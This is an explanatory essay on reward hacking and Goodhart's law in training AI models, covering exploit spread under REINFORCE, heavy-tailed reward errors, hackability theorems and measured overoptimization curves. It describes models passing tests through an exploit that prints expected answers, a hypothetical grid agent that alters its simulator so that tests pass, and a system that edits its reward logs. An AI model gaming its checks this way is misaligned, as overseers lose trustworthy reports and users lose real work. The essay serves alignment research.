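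The 96% figure also assumes that all other outputs score equally. Suppose instead that 1% of the model's original outputs were correct programs that scored as high as the exploit. Both would gain the same factor of 22,000, so correct programs would still outnumber exploits ten to one. A model at the optimum would then write correct programs 91% of the time and use the exploit 9% of the time. An exploit is therefore most likely to take over on tasks so hard that the original model rarely writes a correct program.

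Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates a starting belief in light of evidence. The starting policy is the prior belief, and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence from the score. On this reading, a one-point lead at β = 0.1 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of an output, even if the lead comes from a flaw in the scorer. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, warns that this kind of reweighting can amplify errors in a learned reward.

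Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can fail. The target may not describe what people want, or the training may not get close to the target. In the program example, the target is wrong, so better training makes the exploit more frequent.

Removing the penalty would not help, because the optimal policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues note that this happens even when the reward has no errors, and regard it as a separate flaw.

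### What a policy-gradient update does

PPO and other policy-gradient methods repeatedly make better-scoring behaviour more likely, without calculating this optimum. *Models Don't Get Reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes that the score comes only after the model has acted.

In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, each sampled output y changes the weights by

η × (r(y) − b) × gradient of ln π(y)

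where η is the step size and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score. The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make this output more probable. The score determines only how far they move and whether they move forwards or backwards. An exploit and an honest answer with the same score get the same treatment, because nothing in the rule depends on how the output earned its score.

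A toy policy illustrates this. Its only adjustable number is the log-odds of using the exploit, and it starts with a 0.1% probability of using it. The exploit again scores 1 and everything else 0, there is no KL penalty, and the baseline is the current average score. If p is the current probability of the exploit, each sampled output raises the log-odds by η × p × (1 − p) on average. The figures below come from applying this average update repeatedly with η = 0.1.

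| Exploit's share of outputs | Outputs sampled so far |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | about 9,050 |
| 10% | about 10,000 |
| 50% | about 10,130 |
| 96% | about 10,430 |

This policy has only a tendency to use the exploit, and training strengthens that tendency until the exploit makes up nearly all of the output. The policy cannot represent the score, so it cannot aim for a high one.

The exploit spreads slowly at first because an update can reinforce it only when it appears in the samples, which is rare early on. A developer who inspected the policy after 9,000 outputs would find the exploit in about 1% of answers and might dismiss it as noise. Real runs are noisier, and one update to a large network affects its answers to many prompts at once, so these timings are not a reliable guide to a real system.

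Some commenters thought the post overstated how little information a policy gets about its reward. PPO also trains a second network, called a critic, to predict reward, and in many systems the critic and the policy share weights, so training the critic also changes weights the policy uses. One commenter concluded that, for most practical purposes, the policy gets all the information it needs about the reward. Decision transformers even take reward directly as an input. Shared weights make it easier for a policy to learn to track its score, but they don't guarantee that it will, and the toy policy came to rely on the exploit without any such information.

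### Limits of selection and training pressure

Training can't reinforce a behaviour that the policy never tries. A language model gives almost every text some probability above zero, but Wahi argues that this is usually the wrong thing to look at, because a behaviour with a positive probability can still be out of reach in practice. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a billion, a run that samples a million outputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it even once, assuming its probability stays the same. The formula for the optimal policy doesn't account for this. With a score advantage of 1 and β at 0.04, that policy would use the exploit 99% of the time.

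But the probability of an exploit can change during training. Gao and colleagues observe that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning step modifies the policy that the previous step produced. A model that almost never writes 230-token answers can learn to write them by first moving to 120 tokens and then to 150, if each increase raises the score. The exploration limit therefore protects more against exploits that require several unusual actions at once and earn nothing when only some of them are taken.

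Gradient descent also changes a policy in small steps, so a high-scoring policy may be out of reach if all the policies near it score badly. One commenter on *Models Don't Get Reward* used this point to dispute the idea that reinforcement learning obviously favours a model that aims at something close to its reward. The post's author replied that "selection pressure" towards a model meant only that the model would score highly, and that whether training would find it was very much an open question. Anyone who uses Goodhart's Law to argue that training "selects for" a policy should make clear whether they mean that the policy would score highly or that training would find it.

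Selection can exploit an error in a score only if the error favours some outputs over others. If a scorer rates every answer to a prompt two points too high, best-of-n still picks the same answer. In the KL-penalized optimum, the extra factor of exp(2/β) appears in both the numerator and Z, so it cancels. In REINFORCE, a baseline that tracks the average score rises by the same two points, so the updates do not change. A scorer can therefore be badly calibrated and still be safe to optimize.

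A real run may also stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the Bayesian result as what training approaches as it converges, and adds that in practice explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs. The 96% figure is the end point for one value of β. Stopping earlier would leave the exploit rarer, though in the toy policy the rise from 10% to 96% took only a small part of the run.

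Finally, how often a policy uses an exploit doesn't show what the policy has learned. *Models Don't Get Reward* discusses an agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent kept going right. As in Turner's example of the red goal, training had rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally, and the agent had learned to go right.

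The program-writing model could similarly have learned a habit of printing expected answers, a goal of passing tests, or an interest in the score itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect an interest in the score: training reinforces an aim more widely if it applies to every task. Turner had also considered this reason.

Training can indirectly reinforce a system's desire for a high recorded score, even if nobody intended to reward that desire. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* considers a system that wants to raise the reward number in its log files. If its best option is to pass the tests, the reward used in training rises along with the logged number, and training reinforces the desire. Training does not favour the system if it edits the logs without changing the reward used in training.

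### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also optimize the text a model receives. Wahi compares three things they can adjust in response to a score: a model's weights, the selection of its outputs, and lasting text such as instructions or stored examples. His paper presents a framework and no new experiments on language models, so it is more useful for analysing a case than as evidence of how often exploits occur.

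| | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which sampled output the system returns | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| Usual limit | Training compute, data, KL penalty | Number of draws per prompt | Search effort, or the length and number of edits |
| What people can inspect | The parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choice among them | The text, though its effects are hard to predict |
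| Main caution | Training may not find a behaviour that the model could represent | More draws can turn up rarer errors in the scorer | A small edit can have a large effect |

Wahi cites a production system in which an automatic process revised the prompt and a language model judged the results. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. This is good evidence that a prompt can pick up an exploit without any change to weights. Because it comes from one system and not a controlled comparison, it can't show whether prompts are more or less prone to exploits than the alternatives.

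Of the three, the one that can move a model's behaviour furthest is not necessarily the most dangerous. Wahi tests this with an exact calculation on five possible outputs. In one version, the scorer gives its top mark to a nearly worthless output with a starting probability of 0.5%. Best-of-4,096 returns that output almost every time. Exponential reweighting with β at 0.05 raises its probability to 33%, and a restricted adjustment that stands in for a prompt raises it to only 11%.

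In another version, the scorer gives its top mark to a worthless output that the model already produces half the time. The same restricted adjustment raises that output's frequency to 92%, so the restriction does almost nothing about this common flaw, although it protected against a rare one. The stand-in is a mathematical convenience, and real prompts may behave differently, but the example is enough to refute a fixed ranking.

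A cap on KL divergence can still provide a limited guarantee. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that moving a policy by a given KL divergence changes its average error by at most M × √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this bound is a tenth of M. At 2 nats it is M, the most the average could change anyway, so it gives no protection. Best-of-16 already reaches 1.8 nats by the usual formula. A cap on the number of words in a prompt edit doesn't provide even this guarantee, because a short edit can cause a large change in behaviour.

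Many systems combine the three, and small effects can then multiply. Suppose a revised prompt raises the frequency of the program-writing model's exploit from one in 1,000 outputs to one in 100. Best-of-100 then returns the exploit 63% of the time, up from 9.5%. If the developers train a new model on the selected programs, it may learn to produce the exploit without the prompt or the selection step. A check on the final training stage alone could miss where the exploit came from, since the exploit would already make up most of the training data.

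## When pressure toward a flawed score lowers the real objective

Training on a flawed proxy lowers the true objective only if the behaviour that becomes more common displaces something better. If the program-writing model faces a task so hard that all its genuine attempts fail, an exploit that just prints the expected answers is about as useful as the programs it replaces, unless it misleads someone into relying on it. Training then raises the proxy and leaves the true objective roughly unchanged.

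Whether a fall in true reward counts as a failure depends on the baseline. Overoptimization begins as soon as true reward passes its peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts proxy optimization as reward hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. A policy that gains ten points of true reward and then loses four is overoptimized, but it isn't reward hacking under this definition because it is still six points better than the base policy.

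Researchers have proved several theorems about when the true objective falls. Some describe a policy that maximizes the proxy, though training may never reach such a policy. Others describe the policies an optimization process passes through on the way.

### Independent error slows improvement without reversing it

The simplest model treats a score as value plus error:

U = V + X

Here U is the proxy score, V is the output's worth under the true objective, and X is the scorer's error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The expected value of an output with score u is then

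E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a score 4 above the mean predicts a value 2 above the mean, and a score 40 above predicts a value 20 above. If the error's variance is nine times the value's, the same score of 4 above the mean predicts a value only 0.4 above the mean. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always predicts a higher value, even as the gap between score and value widens, which is regressional Goodhart.

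This happens because, with normal distributions, two moderate deviations are much more likely than one large one. If value and error both have variance 1, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from a value of 2 and an error of 2 as from a value of 0 and an error of 4.

The same holds for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its reweighting factor, exp(U/β), equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the policy favours high value as strongly as it would with an error-free score at the same β. If V and X each have variance 1, the average value is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β² nats. The average value is therefore the square root of the divergence, or about 3.2 at 10 nats. An error-free score would give an average of about 4.5 at the same divergence. The error reduces the gain in value at a given divergence, but no amount of optimization turns that gain into a loss.

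The fact that a proxy is imperfect therefore does not prove that it must fail under enough pressure. That conclusion also requires a premise about the proxy's errors.

### When one large error explains a high score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, keep the same formula but change the distribution of the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if P(X > x), the probability of exceeding x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

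The table shows the difference. Value is normally distributed with variance 1 in both columns. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does.

| Score | Expected value, normal error of equal variance | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
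| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

A score of 20 in the last column could come from a value of 10 and an error of 10, or from an ordinary value near 0 and an error of 20. An error of 10 is only about 15 times as likely as an error of 20, but a value of 0 is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as a value of 10. An output with this score is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with a large scoring error.

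Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for the case where only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept. They assume that error and value are independent, that the error satisfies a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, and that the value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. As the threshold rises without limit, the average value of the kept outputs returns to the average for all outputs. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, which suggests something worse than they prove, since value does not fall below where it began. A developer who stops at a score of 3 in the table also keeps the whole gain, because the loss occurs only under stricter selection.

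Heavy tails also undermine KL penalties, because a rare behaviour adds little to the divergence however extreme it is. Suppose the starting policy's errors follow the same Student's t distribution, and a new policy behaves the same way except that one output in 100 has an error above 1,000. The starting policy produces such errors about once in a billion outputs, so the divergence is about 0.15 nats, but the average score rises by about 15 points. If instead one output in 100,000 has an error above a million, the score rises by the same 15 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's errors were normal with variance 1, putting one output in 100 above 1,000 would produce a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

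Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof applies to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If value is light-tailed, a tiny divergence barely changes its average, so the KL penalty allows enormous scores with almost no improvement in value. The formula for the optimal policy also fails because its normalizing sum Z is infinite, and no optimum exists.

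This theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, which might let value grow too. Training would also have to sample the one-in-a-billion outputs before it could reinforce them.

If error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that the optimal policy's average value grows without bound as the KL penalty approaches zero. Their argument requires an optimal policy to exist at each penalty, as it does in the normal example.

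#### What they found in real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, though consistent with light tails.

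Samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found had a very low probability under Llama and only a modest score. A policy that used it 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points on average.

This is fairly good evidence against a heavy-tailed failure in these two models. It does not extend to rewards such as trading profit, and a better search might find higher scores. Light-tailed scores also suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them.

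Independent light-tailed error should not cause the real objective to fall, but Gao and colleagues measured declines when they optimized against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the error and the real objective are not independent, since whatever produces a large error may also make the output worse. They also consider whether the reward models in the two studies have different tails.

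Kwa and colleagues' example of dependence between error and value is useful because its scorer has no bias at any level of value. Value is normal with variance 1. Outputs with values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and the scorer rates all other outputs exactly right. An output scoring above 6 is then more than a million times as likely to be a middling output with a large positive error as one whose value is above 6. As the score threshold rises, the average value of the outputs above it approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the middling outputs need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, checking that a reward model is right on average isn't enough to rule out this failure.

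### Features that the score leaves out

Error and value can also depend on each other because they compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but a constraint limits how much of everything the world can contain at once. The robot increases the proxy step by step, and by assumption the proxy eventually reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

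Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, the other two attributes start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero. Utility is 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. Further shifts still raise the proxy, but they reduce the omitted attributes by more than they increase the measured ones. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1, the other two are zero, and utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

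Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, though they note that this minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large only if, for every utility level, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. When this condition holds, optimization eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

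The boundedness condition rules out cases where a system can trade one attribute for another forever without changing total utility. This would be possible if each unit of revenue gained meant losing one unit of diversity, and the two were worth exactly the same. When the condition holds, taking such trades far enough lowers total utility.

This result applies in the limit of complete optimization. The decline begins somewhere before that limit, but the result does not specify where, and in the recommendation example a developer who stopped halfway would get the best outcome available. The result also depends on a real trade-off. If the system can still raise revenue without reducing diversity, the omitted attribute, then diversity need not suffer until that slack runs out.

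### When no improvement in the proxy can do harm

A proxy that leaves out part of the true objective does not always conflict with it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when increasing the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the functions rank any two of those policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

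"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy hackable if raising the proxy score can lower the true reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because any gain on the proxy adds at least one point, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

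This example assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, even the first proxy becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 points from the proxy, but its true reward is 1. One that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on both.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if no change within that set does this. If the set contains an open region, where any small enough adjustment to the action probabilities stays inside the set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies the same way, or one of them must rate all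 policies equally. The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, but no assumption about how the environment works. It also applies to the set of policies that nearly maximize the proxy, because that set contains an open region.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition: the policies' visit counts, their discounted frequencies of each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the result fails even for two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy that doesn't rank them equally either gives the same order or reverses it, which makes it hackable.

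These theorems concern whether a harmful pair of policies exists anywhere in the set, not whether either policy is optimal or whether training would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. By their definition, a policy of neglecting the dishes to solve climate change would help make a dishwashing robot's reward hackable, though training is very unlikely to reach that policy. The result is best read as a limit on guarantees, because a developer who allows a broad range of policies can't rely on the proxy alone to rule out harm and needs to know which policies training can reach.

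### Why improvement can turn into decline

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trace how a policy changes during optimization. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which it increases fastest, and the angle between two of these directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

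In a simplified model, answers can gain up to 1 unit of useful detail and up to 3 units of padding. The proxy is detail plus padding, and the true objective is detail minus half the padding. Optimization starts with no detail or padding and moves in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

Optimization first adds detail and padding equally. When both reach 1, the proxy has risen from 0 to 2 and the true objective from 0 to 0.5. The answer can't take any more detail, so optimization then adds only padding, which raises the proxy to 4 and lowers the true objective to −0.5. The true objective falls because no changes remain that improve both measures, even though the proxy's definition has stayed the same.

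Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in the full space of policies. If the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart and optimization starts inside the solid, the true reward rises at first. Each time the route hits a face, it turns, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The proxy's gain per unit of movement also shrinks at each turn, which makes a decline more likely later. This analysis describes a sequence of policies under steepest ascent, which the researchers expect real training algorithms to follow only roughly.

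They then derive a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that a developer thinks could separate the true reward from the proxy. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

In the padding example, the proxy's direction has length 1.41 and the true angle is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 1 on the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the process at the turn, before the true objective declines.

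The researchers tested how often optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a random one. They varied the strength of optimization through a regularization setting and did not train neural networks. As optimization strengthened, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The paper reasonably describes the effect as common, though most cases showed no such drop. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew their environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

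The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ could begin to fall. If the developer's estimate of θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### The curve as best-of-n takes more draws

For methods that select among a model's finished outputs, researchers can describe the result at every level of pressure without assuming that training converges. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies families of such methods in which raising one setting, such as the number of draws in best-of-n, steadily shifts probability toward higher-scoring outputs.

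The program-writing model illustrates how a peak arises. Suppose the top 0.1% of its outputs by score use the exploit and are worth nothing. Every other output is worth its rank, from 0 for the lowest-scoring to almost 1 for the highest. The average value of the highest-scoring of n outputs is then n/(n + 1) × 0.999^(n+1).

| Draws (n) | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
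| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 |

At first, more draws help the developer find better honest programs. After 31 draws, the growing risk of returning the exploit outweighs that benefit. At around 700 draws, the developer does no better than with one.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that the true reward changes direction at most once as pressure toward the flawed score increases. The true reward can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily from the start. Although the theorem's title refers to the inevitability of reward hacking, the theorem allows for steady improvement.

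The theorem is stated for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and 0 otherwise. The average value under best-of-n is then 0.61 at three draws, about 0.05 at 45 and over 0.99 at 5,000, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if average value, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. Otherwise, as draws increase, average value could recover after a measured decline or fall again after a recovery.

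Where there is a single peak, a developer can look for it directly. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that chooses the number of draws using outputs with both proxy and true scores, so it needs some trustworthy measurements of the true objective.

### An agent that fully maximizes a fixed score

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes a proxy fixed in advance. They call the proxy *consequentialist* because it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains software for an energy grid and is scored on outages and simulation tests. It loosens safety thresholds to reduce protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

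One model defines catastrophe as performance below a chosen safety threshold, which lies between the performance of two policies. The first is chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective, and is mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second skilfully maximizes a random reward function, and may rearrange the world with no regard for what people want. The model assumes that the second policy does much worse on the true objective.

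The main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward to keep performance at or above that threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × KL(s ‖ b)

Here s is the safety threshold, and b is a number slightly above the average true reward from maximizing a random reward function. KL(s ‖ b) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and b. The highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome is a. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the proxy must specify many acceptable alternatives, and the requirement grows.

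For example, if s is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not obviously impossible to provide. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger, because they estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on both the theorem and estimates like these.

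It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about any other. But human preferences have patterns, which is why reward models are useful. A second theorem covers the case where outcomes fall into groups and an agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups. The researchers argue that the requirement could still be enormous, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

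Limited optimization gives a different result, called Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others in the actual environment, then for any positive information budget, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure beat the uninformed baseline. This is again an existence proof, and it does not show which level a developer should choose.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem is about an optimal policy, but developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a system with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues write that such a system is not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective, and that researchers still need to establish when it is safe.

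### Using the theorems to judge an argument

A theorem about optimal policies does not forecast the outcome of a finite training run, though people often cite one as if it did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete proxy can lower the true objective by an arbitrarily large amount, but their theorem assumes that optimization eventually attains the highest possible proxy value. It does not imply that the next 10,000 training updates will make an assistant worse. The run might end while the true objective is still rising, and the theorem does not show when that objective will peak.

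A run can also lower the real objective long before it reaches an optimum. In the padding example, the decline starts at half the maximum proxy score. Predicting how a particular run will go therefore requires facts about that run, and the theorems show which facts to collect.

| Check | What to find out | What would support a forecast of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Error tails | Whether people who judge the highest-scoring outputs think they deserve their scores | A few very large errors account for the top scores, or the outputs with large errors are also worse |
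| Omitted features | What people care about that the score ignores, and how far it can fall | The policy can gain score only by giving up something more valuable |
| Reachable policies | Which exploits appear in samples, or lie a few rewarded steps away | Training has already begun to reinforce an exploit that displaces better behaviour |
| Stopping point | How far training or selection will go, and where the true objective was last measured | The run will continue well past the last point at which the true objective was still rising |

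The question-answering policy that learned to write longer answers shows how the checks work together. Nobody reported the tails of its reward model's errors, so the first check is unresolved. The reader's time is a plausible omitted feature, because a longer answer takes longer to read and the score need not reflect that. The policy could clearly learn to write longer answers. But when the run stopped, the simulated judges still tended to prefer its answers to the original model's. These facts give a reason to expect the real objective to fall if training kept lengthening the answers, but they don't show that training had already passed the peak.

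## Reading the measured curves of reward-model overoptimization

To find where a run passes its peak, researchers have to measure the true objective many times during optimization. Paying people to judge that many answers is expensive, so in their 2022 experiments Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true objective.

### The 2022 experiments

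The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model in such experiments is much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

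The researchers then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, they generated up to 60,000 answers per prompt from a fixed policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO to train the policy on the proxy's scores, usually with no KL penalty. Most experiments used a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit is one standard deviation.

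Under both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, with different values for each method. This β is different from the weight on a KL penalty, which is also usually written β.

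### Finding the peak and the return to zero

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The gold reward returns to zero where the bracketed term in each formula is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
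| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at the return to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at the return to zero, divided by KL at the peak | 4 | e², about 7.4 |

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

To illustrate how to use the table with invented coefficients, suppose best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws by the usual best-of-n formula. It returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

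If α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats, and returns to zero near 55 nats. The starting policy has a gold reward of zero, so a policy between 7.4 and 55 nats is overoptimized but still better than the starting policy.

The position of the reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20, but at 2.25 nats the two curves differ by only about 5% (1.20 and 1.26). A developer who fits the formula to the early part of a run may therefore match every measurement closely and still be badly wrong about where the peak is.

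### How far the formulas can be trusted

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results out to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They also checked that the reinforcement learning formula extrapolated to larger distances, but this was a weaker test because they had chosen that formula after seeing all the data. Neither formula comes from a theory. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that fit and extrapolated best, although its slope is infinite at the starting point and they doubt that it holds there.

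The best-of-n formula must also fail when d is large enough. The reward it predicts falls without limit as d grows, but selection can't return an answer worse than the worst one the policy can write.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so the smaller β alone made the peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it.

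The curves are averages over many prompts. Single prompts do not follow them, and on any one prompt more selection may raise or lower the gold reward. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 it was a tornado, at −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55.

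### What the curves suggest about the optimizer

The divergence, measured in nats, grows only with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, while in the PPO runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The rise and the fall of the reward curve both spanned far more nats under PPO.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO gained less gold reward at first for a given rise in the proxy score, but reached a higher peak.

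Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so the fall in its curve can't come from a policy that has learned to pursue a high score. PPO produced a similar fall against the same kind of proxy, so training pressure is enough to explain the PPO curve, though a policy that pursued the score could have produced it too.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of a KL penalty, a common safeguard, and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much like ending the run early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, a developer who cites a KL penalty as protection still has to show that the policy stops before the gold reward peaks.

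Gao and colleagues also connect their two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the gold reward rises more slowly even at the start. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because larger proxies are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

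The second attribution rests partly on elimination, since independent, normally distributed errors can't make the gold reward fall. But heavy-tailed errors, or errors that depend on an answer's worth, could also make it fall. The researchers themselves say that causal Goodhart would look just like regressional Goodhart in these experiments. The Goodhart labels are a plausible guess at why the gold reward changes in the way the constants measure.

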